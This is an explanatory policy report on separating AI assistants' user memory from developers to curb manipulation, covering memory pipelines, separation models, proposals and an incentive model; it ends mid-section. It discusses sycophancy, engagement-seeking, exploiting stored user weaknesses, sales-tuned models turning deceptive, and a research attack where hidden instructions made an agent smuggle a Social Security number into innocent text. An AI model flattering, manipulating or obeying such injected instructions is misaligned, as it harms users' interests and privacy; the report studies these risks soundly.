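# Separating User Memory from AI Developers to Reduce the Incentive to Manipulate

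## How assistants remember users, and what separation means

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep a lasting record of each user, including details about their work, family, diet and past worries. An assistant uses this record, the *memory store*, to tailor its answers. The company that holds the store is usually also a *developer*, meaning that it trains a model and offers an assistant built on it, and it earns money from the assistant's use. It therefore knows a good deal about its users and profits from what they do next. One proposed law would place the memory store with a separate company, in the hope of weakening the developer's incentive to manipulate people or keep them talking.

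Memory of this kind is only a few years old. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces how companies have described it. In 2024 OpenAI offered memory as a way to avoid repeating information. By April 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was writing about systems that "get to know you over your life", and Microsoft and Meta were making similar promises. Tools for inspecting the record came later in some products. In November 2026 Google began rolling out a page where Gemini users can see, edit and delete what the assistant remembers (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

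### One fact, from remark to reply

Suppose a user asks for help with a dinner party and mentions that she is vegetarian. As Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a trained model is a set of billions of numbers, called parameters, and typing a message does not change them. An assistant can seem to remember her diet because software around the model keeps notes and gives them back to the model later.

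To make a note, the software gives the conversation to a language model with an instruction to extract facts. *Memory-R2* (2026), a paper on models that manage their own memories, includes one such instruction. Under it, the model acts as a "Personal Information Organizer" and writes short, self-contained facts about preferences, relationships, plans and so on, each tagged with the conversation turn it came from. A typical fact would be "User is vegetarian".

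Companies differ on when their assistants save memories. ChatGPT's first version made notes during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its successor, introduced in April 2025 and rebuilt in 2026, as a background process that summarizes many past chats without being asked. Researchers have examined how much of what ChatGPT remembers was saved at users' request. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves topics during the conversation but by default leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects.

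Next, the system compares the new fact with those it already holds. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes this step as a choice to add, update or delete an entry, or to do nothing. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that she went. This step can introduce mistakes. In a hypothetical example from Loomba and Leong, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who likes sponge cake, and the system wrongly infers that the user no longer has the allergy. A memory store therefore contains guesses as well as things the user has said, and a wrong guess affects later answers until somebody notices it.

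The finished entry is stored in something like an ordinary database, where the company can look it up, correct it or erase it. OpenAI says in *Memory in ChatGPT* that it keeps saved memories separately from chat history, so deleting the March conversation does not necessarily delete the entry.

In September the user asks for lunches she can cook ahead, without mentioning meat. To answer, many systems search their stored notes. They convert the question and each note into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings, and retrieve the notes closest to the question. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes this as picking the top *K* entries by similarity, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* examined a system where *K* is five. Other products skip the search. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes a preference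 that Claude noted on Tuesday being inserted before the user's first message on Thursday.

Either way the note ends up in the text that the model reads. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, write the input as

*I* = *S* + *M* + *q*

where *S* is the system prompt (the standing instructions that come with the assistant), *M* is the set of memories, *q* is the user's question, and the plus sign means joining one text to the next. The moment when the model reads *I* and writes its reply is *answer time*. Our vegetarian typed only *q*. ChatGPT may list some of the sources behind a personalised reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

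A short *M* can change an assistant's answer a great deal. OpenAI published two answers to the same request for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggested Marina Bay, Chinatown and perhaps the beaches of Sentosa. With memory, it suggested wildlife parks and photography, avoided crowded food halls, treated strong air conditioning in the hotel as essential, and advised skipping Sentosa. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show what memory can do at its best but are little evidence of how often it helps.

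### Using a fact and training on a conversation

Developers can also use these conversations for training, which alters the model itself, unlike the steps above. *Post-training* is the stage that shapes how a model behaves towards users, after it has learned from general text. OpenAI says that it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the relevant setting is on. In Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the Keep activity setting controls whether chats are used for training, and the Memory setting controls whether past chats personalise replies. Human reviewers also read some Gemini chats and suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it trains on chats if the user allows it, and that it first detaches those chats from the user's ID. The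 permission requirement has narrow exceptions, such as conversations flagged for safety review.

A note in the memory store affects one user's answers, starting with the next conversation, and that user can delete it. Training on user chats affects the answers everyone gets from the resulting model, and users have no entry to delete because, as Anthropic puts it, models do not store text like a database. If post-training has rewarded flattery, the model will flatter even a new user whose memory store is empty. Moving the store to another company would not change that behavior. A ban on training with user chats, in turn, would not stop an assistant from exploiting a weakness recorded in the memory store when it answers.

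### Four roles in one company

Storing memories, answering questions, training models and earning revenue are separate activities, and the technology doesn't require one company to do them all. OpenAI does all four. It sells subscriptions, and on 9 February 2026 it began testing advertisements in the United States. These may appear on its Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go.

Advertising in ChatGPT shows how these roles connect. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that the company ranks eligible advertisements by relevance, advertisers' bids and other factors. If the user has ad personalisation and memory on, OpenAI can also use memories and recent chats to choose the advertisement. The company promises that advertisements run on systems separate from the chat model, that advertisers cannot alter answers or see anyone's chats, and that it does not "optimize for time spent". These promises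 amount to a voluntary *information barrier*, a rule or technical control that stops one part of a company from seeing what another part knows. The barrier separates advertising from answering, but both can draw on the memory store.

Google tells Gemini users that it does not use their chats to show them ads and that it will tell them clearly if this changes. So the mix of roles varies by developer, and a developer can change it on its own.

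Subscriptions link memory to revenue less visibly. OpenAI gives paying Plus and Pro customers more memory capacity, which makes memory part of what it sells. Memory built up over several years also raises the *switching cost*, meaning what a user loses in time, money or quality by changing provider. *Portability*, the ability to move stored data to another service in a form it can use, makes switching easier. In March 2026, Google launched a tool for bringing memories into Gemini from other assistants. The user gives the old assistant a prompt and pastes the summary it writes into Gemini. Anthropic has an experimental feature for import and export. But portability only copies the data, so the old provider keeps its version until the user deletes it, and the new provider combines the same roles as the old one did.

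### Persuasion, manipulation, engagement and sycophancy

People often run these four words together, and a law aimed at one of them could easily miss the others.

*Persuasion* is influence through reasons that a person can weigh. For example, when a user is deciding whether to cycle to work, an assistant might compare the cost and journey times, then argue for cycling. The user can check the figures and disagree.

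*Manipulation* means influencing a person by bypassing their judgement or exploiting a weakness, for an end they would not endorse. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a think-tank brief on assistants that act across many services, raises the possibility of a system that detects that someone spends more impulsively when her calendar is overbooked. An assistant would be manipulating her if it waited until her calendar was overbooked to offer her an annual plan "for the next ten minutes only".

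*Engagement* is how often and how long people use a product, when treated as a goal. An assistant serves engagement when it fully answers a question about boiling eggs, then hints at one more trick so that the user writes again. Frequent use isn't necessarily bad, since a person practising Spanish may want a daily lesson. The worry is about a company that counts time spent on its product as success, whatever the user gets from it.

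*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a model might praise a user's ambition instead of pointing out an arithmetic error in her business plan. Hannoon and colleagues use the term *memory-induced sycophancy* for cases where stored beliefs make a model more likely to agree with the user than to respond truthfully. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, so it is hard to address by changing corporate incentives.

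### Degrees of separation

Most of the vocabulary for dividing a company comes from telephone regulation. Cave's *Six Degrees of Separation* lists variants of operational separation for European operators. *International Benchmark*, a comparison by the Italian operator TIM, reports that the British regulator Ofcom identified eight possible models for the telephone company BT in 2016. For a memory store, four degrees of separation are enough.

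| Degree, from weak to strong | What the rule requires | What it would mean for a memory store |
|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | One part of the company cannot see what another part knows | Advertising or training staff cannot open the store; the assistant still can |
| Functional separation | Distinct units of one company, with separate staff, systems and rules on what passes between them | A memory unit releases facts to the assistant unit under fixed rules, and might serve rival assistants on the same terms |
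| Legal separation | Distinct companies, which may have the same owner | A subsidiary holds the store, with its own directors and accounts, and its profits go to the developer's parent company |
| Ownership separation | Distinct companies with different owners | An outside company holds the store and has no share in the developer's profits, unless a contract gives it one |

*Structural separation* forbids one company from running both activities, so it covers the last two rows of the table. The first two rows are rules on how a single company runs both. In American telephone regulation, however, the phrase often means separate subsidiaries under one parent, which is legal separation in the table.

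Only the step from legal to ownership separation changes who profits. A subsidiary's managers may follow every rule on data and still know that their parent company gains when the assistant sells more advertising. Some of the telephone models try to address this without a sale. One gives senior managers in the separated business their own incentives, and a stronger one adds a divisional board with non-executive directors independent of the group. A memory unit built this way might pay its managers for accuracy and security, regardless of the assistant's revenue. The telephone and banking cases can help settle whether people inside one group really behave as though the group's profits did not concern them.

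### What the developer still reads

Even under ownership separation, the developer still has access to the memories, because its model must receive *M* to use it. If the vegetarian's note is in a vault owned by a charity, the developer's system will still receive it when she asks about lunch. Encryption does not usually prevent this. New America points out that encryption protects data on its way to an assistant, but that the assistant needs the plain text to summarise it, draw inferences from it or act on it.

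The developer may also keep what it receives. A reply such as "here are five vegetarian lunches" repeats a remembered fact about the user's diet and is saved in the chat history. OpenAI tells users that if they turn memory off and later turn it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. A developer that lost the official memory store but kept the conversations could build another in the same way. A law on separation would have to cover chat logs as well as saved notes to prevent the developer from keeping a second record of the user.

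Extraction raises a similar difficulty, because someone has to run a model over the March conversation to find the fact in it. If the developer does this and passes the notes along, it sees everything and decides what to keep. If the memory company does it, that company needs the whole conversation, so a second business holds what the user said in private.

A separate holder of user memory could still do things that a developer has little reason to do. It could release only the fact that a question requires, log every request, or serve several competing assistants from one store, as in the Human Context Protocol, a design for user-controlled memory. Each of these measures limits what the developer can learn or how easily it can lock customers in, but none changes how the developer makes money. A company funded by advertising still wants attention after it loses access to the memory, though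 it may be less able to target a particular person's weaknesses. A developer whose post-training rewards users' approval still produces agreeable models.

Separation also has drawbacks. Answers may get worse if the holder releases too little, and another company has to protect very sensitive records and find a way to fund itself. In its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Structural Separation in Regulated Industries*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body, advises governments to compare the benefits and costs of structural measures with those of behavioural measures, which are rules on a company's conduct. For AI assistants, the comparison starts with which of the developer's incentives would change if someone else held the memory store, how much they would change, and how the arrangement could harm users.

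## Proposals for keeping memory outside the AI developer

Since the middle of 2025, computer scientists, lawyers and software companies have published several plans for moving user memory out of AI developers' control. Most are meant to let people switch assistants without starting over, or to better protect sensitive records. Fewer mention manipulation, and none relies on a law forbidding one company to own both the memory store and the model.

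### The plans and their aims

*Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Human Context Protocol (HCP). Companies currently personalise services by watching what people do, inferring what they like and storing those inferences. Because language models can read ordinary sentences, users could instead write down what they want, keep it in a layer they control, and let any assistant consult it. They would decide which parts each assistant may read and could withdraw permission later. The proposal includes a working prototype.

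*Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the same case and addresses objections about adoption and market incentives. In a version posted on SSRN, a site for working papers, Shah and colleagues argue that HCP would make it easier to switch between AI services and make the market for them more competitive.

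*Human Context Protocol* (HCP), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, centres on a server that sits between assistants such as ChatGPT and the programs that store and retrieve memories. The server gives the assistant tools to define how the user's preferences are organised, search them and update them. It works the same way with any assistant or memory program, so a user could replace the assistant and keep the memory. The lab runs this work with Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, under a project called *Loyal Agents*. The project's stated concern is AI agents optimised for "vendors, platforms, or hidden incentives" at the user's expense. This is close to the concern about manipulation, but HCP itself only governs what an assistant learns about a person.

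Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, gives an engineer's reasons. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, an essay that he reposted on his website in December 2025, he argues that building models and protecting data take different skills, and that separate data stores would let each improve at its own pace. His main concern is integrity, meaning that data are accurate and that nobody has tampered with them. He sets six requirements for a store:

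- It takes in data from many sources, including what other systems have inferred about the user.
- Many different models can draw on it.
- It can prove that its data are accurate, for instance to a bank considering a loan.
- The user decides who sees which parts, can revoke access quickly and can check who has looked.
- It resists attackers who want to read the data and attackers who want to change them.
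- People can use it without security training.

Schneier discloses a professional stake in the idea. He works at a company called Inrupt on an extension of Solid, Tim Berners-Lee's system for keeping personal data in stores that users control.

Schneier also ties separation to manipulation more directly than the other designers do. He expects AI to have a harder time manipulating people who control their own memory stores, since they can inspect the data behind its answers and correct it. This is most convincing when the data is wrong, as when a user finds an entry saying she has got over a gluten allergy and fixes it. She may see no reason to delete an accurate entry, such as one recording that she spends impulsively in busy weeks, unless she guesses how a seller might use it. A reader posting as Morley objected under Schneier's essay that AI can manipulate people "pretty strongly even without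 personal info".

In March 2026 the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence held a two-day workshop on portable memory. The resulting report, Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), argues that when engagement is the main target, systems learn what reliably gets a reaction from people at the expense of what helps them make progress. It proposes portable memory as a way to shift the emphasis towards progress, with the first trials in education, health and workforce services, but does not explain how portability would cause that shift. A tutoring company that earns more when children stay longer would still have that incentive if it borrowed their learning records from someone else.

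Other proposals focus mainly on letting users move their data between services. *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* (Riley, 2025) calls for rights to transfer and delete personal data. Chris Riley, who directs the Data Transfer Initiative, which builds tools for moving data between services, relies on market pressure, since companies have a reason to treat users well if unhappy users leave. He conceded in August 2025 that significant lock-in had not yet arrived. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond a right to request copies and proposes that people gather their data in a secure personal space under their own "dominion", with AI applications running on top of it. Paulius Jurcys, one of the four authors, co-founded Prifina, a personal-data company.

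*Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026), from the software company MacPaw, proposes a file format called Portable Memory, which exports a user's memory as a folder of readable text records with checksums, short codes that reveal any alteration. Unusually, when a user erases an entry, the system writes a "tombstone" naming that entry and everything derived from it, such as inferred facts and cached embeddings. A program that imports the folder applies the tombstones before it adds anything, so an old copy cannot bring a deleted memory back. This lets cooperating companies test whether a memory has been deleted, but a company could still keep a copy without declaring it.

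The proposed laws that target manipulation regulate providers' conduct. In January 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, published a model chatbot bill that restricts the use of personal data to reduce "dangerous and manipulative companion-like features" (EPIC, 2026). The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Valerie Foushee in the US House of Representatives, takes a similar approach. It would let a chatbot provider use personal data beyond the user's own input to shape an answer only if this was necessary to fulfill an express request and the user had consented. The provider could still own the memory store, but it could not sell chat logs or use them to choose or tailor advertisements.

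Most proposals to move the memory store outside the AI developer have aims other than preventing manipulation, while those aimed at manipulation would leave the store with the developer. Schneier calls for separation but not for a ban on joint ownership. HCP is a standard for companies to adopt, and the Stanford report states that it was not designed as regulatory guidance. The EU's Data Governance Act is a closer match because it requires companies that broker data between others to do so through a separate legal entity.

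### One request through the Stanford design

The Stanford report has the fullest description of how an outside store would work. The design consists of the store, a service that checks permissions, a "context router" that chooses what to release, an audit log, and an interface that assistants use. Suppose our vegetarian has moved her memories to an independent company that uses this design, and in September she asks her usual assistant for lunches she can cook ahead.

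| Step | What happens | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Request | She types her question | Her words, her account and the time |
| Search | The assistant asks the outside company, through the interface, for anything relevant to cooking | The search, since its own model wrote it |
| Permission | The authorisation service checks that this assistant may read entries about food | Whether the request succeeded |
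| Selection | The router finds "vegetarian" and "small freezer" in the store and leaves out a note about her divorce | Nothing |
| Release | The interface returns the two facts | Both facts, in plain text |
| Reply | The model suggests five vegetarian lunches that need little freezer space | The whole reply |
| Record | The audit log notes which assistant read which entries, and when | Nothing, unless someone shares the log |
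| Update | She mentions that she now also cooks for her diabetic mother, and the assistant proposes a new entry | Her remark and the proposed entry |

The benefit comes from selecting which memories to share. Today a developer that holds the memory store can connect a user's divorce to a cooking request or anything else. Under this design, the developer learns about the divorce only if the user mentions it or the router selects it as relevant. Stanford HAI treats it as non-negotiable that applications never receive the whole profile. This matters a good deal for manipulation, because an assistant trying to sell something would have to request information about the weakness it would exploit, and the log would record the request.

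Much then depends on the router, because the assistant writes the search and a developer could train it to search broadly. A request for "anything about her mood and spending this month" might look reasonable when the user is shopping for a holiday, and somebody at the memory company has to decide that it isn't. If the company leaves that decision to a language model, it runs into a problem Mark Thompson raised in another comment on Schneier's essay, which is that language models work by probabilities and are poor at enforcing fixed access rules. The Stanford design puts permissions in a separate service, which handles crude cases, such as a recipe assistant asking for medical entries, but doesn't settle what counts as relevant within a category the user has opened.

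### What the developer can rebuild

Two facts per request do not sound like much, but they add up. Suppose the store holds 200 entries and each request releases three of them, chosen at random. After *n* requests the developer has seen, on average, this share of the store:

1 − (1 − 3/200)<sup>*n*</sup>

That comes to 53% after 50 requests and 95% after 200, which a daily user might reach within a few months. Real requests are not random. People ask about dinner far more often than about their divorce, so the developer would see everyday entries quickly and might never see some others. Still, a developer that keeps what it receives will end up with a good copy of the entries its users rely on most.

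According to *We need to talk about chatbot privacy*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, developers are likely to store retrieved memories in some form. A law could require the developer to delete these memories once the model has replied, but let it keep the conversation for safety checks or improvement. However, the replies in that conversation would still depend on the deleted memories.

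*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an observer can learn about a user from an assistant's ordinary answers. The attacker is an outsider that the assistant deals with on the user's behalf, and it has no access to the stored records. It asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and notices that the assistant picks vegetarian places. It repeats the request to see if the choice recurs, then changes the task, perhaps by asking the assistant to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. The attacker concludes that a stored preference explains both choices if the assistant orders vegetarian food, and drops the idea if it orders meat.

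Across four benchmarks, this method scored more than six times as high as the best competing attack at recovering the content of hidden profiles. It also led on three commercial memory services. The competing attacks were weak, so the multiple doesn't show what fraction of a person's profile an attacker would get. Filters on individual replies left much of the information recoverable. A stricter control that kept track across requests reduced the leak but also made the personalised help worse. This trade-off is hard to avoid because an answer that takes the user's diet into account, for example, usually reveals something about it.

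Private context can also leak through routine text, without any telling choice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to spot statistical traces that private context leaves in unrelated text. They tested it on routine answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 15 facts about users' memories, such as health conditions and financial events. It flagged 64% of the cases where a fact was present and about 32% of those where it was absent, an advantage (the difference between the two rates) of 0.319. A judge that looked only for what the text revealed in words had an advantage of 0.058. A single flag is too unreliable to treat as knowledge, but it could still be useful to an advertiser, who needs only better odds.

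Telling a model to keep information confidential can make it leak more. In a separate test with secret numbers, Fairoze and colleagues found that models tended to avoid writing the digits they were protecting, which helped an attacker infer them. On Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker guessed about 5% of digits correctly when the model had a one-line confidentiality instruction and 64% when it had a long, careful one.

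Neither team studied a developer spying on its own users. A developer has advantages over the attackers they studied because it owns the model, can test it as often as it likes and has every user's replies in one place. It would be odd for a law to make a developer delete a record that a user is vegetarian but let it keep three months of that user's vegetarian menus, which suggest the same thing.

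### Devices and sealed servers

The most direct way to keep information from a developer is to process more of it where the developer can't see it. According to Stanford HAI, most memory systems now send users' data to outside models for summarising, filtering and retrieval. A small model on the user's own phone or laptop could do these jobs. It could also answer sensitive questions itself and pass harder ones to a large model only with the user's permission. For the lunch request, the phone might add "vegetarian, small freezer" to the question it sends to the large model. The developer would still see those words, but no outside company would hold the memory store.

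To remove the developer from that last step, the user has to run the answering model too. Brookings' *Context maxxing* (2026) proposes user-controlled deployments of open-source AI, and presents their effect on people's "cognitive agency" as a question for research. A user who runs such a model gives its developer no conversations to mine, but still gets whatever habits the model learned in post-training, including flattery. Law can also discourage local storage. *Memory as cookies?*, an article on European rules, warns that if memory on a user's device is treated like a cookie, companies may face heavier legal duties for it than for memory in the cloud, and may therefore choose the cloud.

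With a *trusted execution environment*, a company could host the memory store without being able to browse it. The environment is a protected area of a server's processor that can work on data while hiding them from the machine's operator. Before sending any data, an outside party can demand *attestation*, cryptographic evidence of which program is running inside. *MemTrust* (2026) describes a memory system built this way, with storage that also hides which records a program is reading, and reports a performance loss below 20%.

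Sealing the memory would not by itself keep the developer from seeing facts about the user, because in *MemTrust* users rent their context to third-party models, and a model outside the sealed area reads the facts as before. The model would also have to run inside the sealed area, with an attested program that sent the reply only to the user and kept no log. The developer would then learn little beyond the traffic. *Architectural separation of memory and capability in AI*, a forum post with a related design, acknowledges that some information would still leak through meaning and metadata, and that the design offers little protection if someone compromises the layer controlling access. Sealing would also weaken oversight, because a developer that can't read conversations will find it harder to notice that its assistant has begun to manipulate people.

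### What a separation rule has to specify

A statute that said only "a developer may not own a memory store" would not settle most of this. The recent American bills were written for other purposes, but their wording shows where such a statute would have gaps.

The first issue for a separation rule is how long providers may keep data. The People-First Chatbot Act would let them keep chat logs for up to five years, which is long enough to rebuild a user's profile from them. A separation rule needs a much shorter limit for released memories, perhaps the time it takes to answer, and must also specify how long providers may keep the replies.

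The definition of a log matters just as much. The same bill defines a chat log as the user's input, the chatbot's output and any record of either. The user doesn't type retrieved memories and the chatbot doesn't write them, so a separation rule should name them explicitly, along with search queries and request times. The rule also has to cover data from other sources. *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, notes that Google's memory tools connect Gemini to Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. Google could hand over every saved note about our vegetarian and still find her restaurant bookings in her email.

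Inferences about users are the easiest thing for a developer to keep. A California bill, described in CalMatters' *AB 2169* (2026), would give users a portable copy of their "contextual data", including anything a model has inferred about them. A comparable Kentucky bill, *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (2026), lists prompts, histories, files, preferences and metadata, but does not mention inferences. Both bills exclude trade secrets. A developer could argue that a numerical profile learned from a user's behaviour is a trade secret. Such a profile may be more useful for influencing the user than the facts she typed. A rule separating memory from developers would therefore have to treat a profile of one person as part of her memory store, whatever form it takes.

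A rule separating memory from the developer also needs a provision on training, because otherwise the developer could lose the memory store and still learn from what it contained. Riley's principles for data transfer leave out training data and model weights. The House bill would require a provider to get adults' affirmative consent before training on their chat logs or personal data, and would forbid such training when the provider knows or should know that the user is a minor. A separation rule could go further and bar training on any conversation into which the software had inserted outside memories.

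The last item, write access, involves a trade-off. The developer's model processes the conversation, so it can readily detect when a preference has changed, and a store it cannot update will become outdated. But whoever writes the entries also influences later answers, including those of competing assistants. A developer could fill the store with guesses that favor its own products, or record trivia there and keep the valuable observations to itself. The Stanford design would record each entry's origin and confidence and separate what the user declared from what a model inferred. A law could also require developers to submit to the store whatever they retain, and could give users the final say over each inference.

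### Objections and replies

Some critics think that keeping memory outside the developer misunderstands personalisation. *The Trust Constraint on Personalized AI*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), calls personalisation a structural requirement for useful AI. A drafting assistant that doesn't know a law firm's habits saves its lawyers less time, and an assistant that knows little about the person asking is more likely to refuse a harmless question or miss a dangerous one. These are good reasons to give the model context but weaker reasons for the developer to own it, because much of the context ICLE describes reaches the model when it answers, as retrieved documents or earlier conversation, and can come from anyone's database.

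A better version of the objection concerns upkeep. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen and Qin, 2026) models memory as something that the user and the platform keep up to date together. If other companies can use the memory as soon as it exists, the platform gains less from maintaining it and does less of the work. In the model, portability and competition therefore increase access to memories today but reduce the stock of memories in the long run. This result is theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on how much maintenance the platform does. Chen and Qin also find that full ownership by either side does worse than intermediate arrangements in which claims come up for renewal. A separation law might apply this finding by paying developers for useful updates.

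ICLE further argues that regulators know too little to prescribe how AI systems should be built, and should instead judge disclosure and outcomes. Supporters of structural separation usually answer that a rule on ownership is simpler to enforce than rules on conduct. This answer is weaker for memory, because a separation law must specify many technical details, and most of them would regulate conduct no matter who owned the memory store.

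Stanford HAI acknowledges that the platforms best placed to build rich memory layers also benefit most from keeping them closed. Its participants hope that open standards and pilots in public services will put pressure on developers to cooperate, and some developers already offer import tools. The standards are still at an early stage. The MacPaw team acknowledges that its two implementations share an author, that only one product uses the format and that no neutral body governs it. At least two other groups have drafted their own formats. Legislators have not required developers to cooperate either. California's bill passed its first committee by eight votes to two in April 2026, but the next committee held it on 14 May. The Kentucky General Assembly's page for *House Bill 559* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to committee in February.

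Earlier attempts are discouraging too. Solid gives people "pods", personal data stores with permissions they can revoke, which is much of what the newer plans would provide. Stanford HAI attributes Solid's limited progress to the difficulty of hosting a pod, an immature set of applications and poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language, though it gives no user figures. One reply is that language models remove some of this friction, because people can now state a preference in a sentence, and assistants that work across many applications make a common store more valuable. That answers the complaint that pods were tiresome to use, but it does less for the shortage of applications, which existed partly because companies with their own data had little reason to read anyone else's. Legally requiring developers to accept outside stores would address that shortage more directly than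 a better interface would.

Finally, a company that holds the intimate records of millions of people is an obvious target for thieves, as is a developer that holds them today. Schneier would rather trust specialists in security than specialists in models. But if the developer keeps its copies, separation gives thieves two places to look. Attackers may also target the assistant instead of the store. Fairoze and colleagues used hidden instructions to make a realistic personal agent encode a US Social Security number in innocent-looking text. On Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered all nine digits in about 74% of trials, though asking for the number directly never worked. A separate store with a strict router would help against such attacks, since an attacker who fools the lunch assistant can only extract what the router has released to it.

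## Economic theory: which incentives depend on who holds the memory

A strict router can stop a developer from learning about a user's divorce, but it doesn't reduce the developer's incentive to sell her something. Whether moving the memory store would reduce that incentive depends on how much the store adds to the profit from manipulating her. Economists have studied most parts of this question, though usually for online shops, software or razor blades.

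### What holding the memory adds

Memory makes influence more effective. A developer that knows a user spends impulsively in busy weeks can make its offer during one, regardless of who stores that information. Without the information, the developer has to guess when to make offers, and most of them will only annoy her.

Memory also raises switching costs, so our vegetarian may put up with a pushier assistant before she leaves. Hagiu (2024) calls these costs "compounding" because they grow with use. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that leaving is psychologically hard when the record holds intimate disclosures and years of coping routines.

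*Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) distinguishes within-user learning, as when a smart thermostat adapts to its owner, from across-user learning, where one customer's data improves the product for others. A memory store mostly supports within-user learning, while training on conversations supports across-user learning, for instance by teaching a model which closing line brings people back. In simulations in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models tuned to win sales also became more deceptive.

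A developer's incentive to manipulate users comes from revenue that rises with engagement or sales, not from knowing about them. A family doctor on a fixed salary knows a lot about her patients but earns nothing by persuading them to come back. Moving the memory store elsewhere would not remove a developer's engagement or sales revenue, though memory can increase that revenue indirectly. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models assistants funded by advertising and subscriptions. In that model, better service makes the advertising more valuable, and memory is one way to improve service.

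### A worked example

A small model shows how these influences combine. Suppose a developer chooses an amount of manipulation, *m*, to maximise

profit = *A*(1 + *bk*)*m* − *cm*²/2 − *Dqm*

The first term is what manipulation earns, the second is what it costs to carry out, and the third is the profit lost when users leave because of it. The symbols mean:

- *A* is the revenue from one unit of manipulation when the assistant knows nothing personal about the user.
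- *k* is 1 if personal context is available at answer time and 0 if it isn't.
- *b* is the boost that personal context gives, so 0.1 means 10% more revenue per unit.
- *c* sets how quickly the cost of manipulation rises, including engineering work and legal risk.
- *q* is the extra chance that a user leaves for each unit of manipulation.
- *D* is the profit the developer loses when a user leaves.

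One more unit of manipulation earns *A*(1 + *bk*) and costs *cm* + *Dq*. The developer does best by increasing *m* until the two are equal, which gives

*m* = [*A*(1 + *bk*) − *Dq*]/*c*

If this is negative, the developer doesn't manipulate. Let *A* = 10, *b* = 0.1, *k* = 1, *D* = 20, *q* = 0.2 and *c* = 10. Then *m* is (11 − 4)/10, or 0.7. The table changes one thing at a time from this starting point, except in the second-to-last row, which combines two changes.

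| Change | In the formula | Best *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Another company stores the memory and supplies the same facts | Nothing changes | 0.7 |
| Users can switch more easily | *q* rises to 0.35 | 0.4 |
| The assistant gets no personal context | *k* falls to 0 | 0.6 |
| Manipulation earns half as much | *A* falls to 5 | 0.15 |
| Personal context is far more powerful | *b* rises to 1 | 1.6 |
| Context is that powerful, but the assistant doesn't get it | *b* = 1 and *k* = 0 | 0.6 |
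| Users prefer flattery | *q* falls to −0.1 | 1.3 |

All these numbers are invented, so the useful result is whether each change raises *m*, lowers it or leaves it the same. Moving the memory store has no effect on *m* unless it also changes what the assistant receives, how easily users can leave or how the developer earns money.

Withholding context reduces *m* by *Ab*/*c*, so its value depends heavily on *b*. A separation law gives up useful personalisation for very little benefit if personal facts make manipulation only slightly more profitable, but withholding those facts removes most of the problem if they double the returns to manipulation. Experiments that give models personal information can help measure *b*.

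Easier switching is less reliable than the table suggests, because a user who can leave at any time is worth less to keep. If *D* fell from 20 to 12 as *q* rose to 0.35, *m* would be 0.68, barely below its starting value.

Training on conversations could enter the formula as a lower *c*, since a developer that has already learned what works on people spends less on finding out. With *c* at 8 and no personal context, *m* is 0.75, higher than the original developer's *m* with full access to memory. A law that moved the memory store away from the developer but allowed training on conversations could therefore leave users slightly worse off.

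If users prefer flattery, easier switching makes things worse, because they can more easily move to whichever assistant flatters them most. The earlier change multiplied *q* by 1.75, and multiplying −0.1 by the same factor raises *m* from 1.3 to 1.45.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides some evidence on the sign of *q*. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. This suggests that *q* is small and positive for extra flattery. But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and Conlon and Schwardmann think current models may be close to the level people like best. If so, *q* is negative up to that level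 and positive beyond it, and competition would keep developers near it instead of driving flattery to zero. The conversations were also short and about set tasks, so they are weak evidence of how someone who has confided in an assistant for two years would respond.

### When a platform knows which products mislead

The formula assumes that knowledge makes manipulation more profitable. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) examines when knowledge leads a platform to manipulate users and when it leads the platform to help them.

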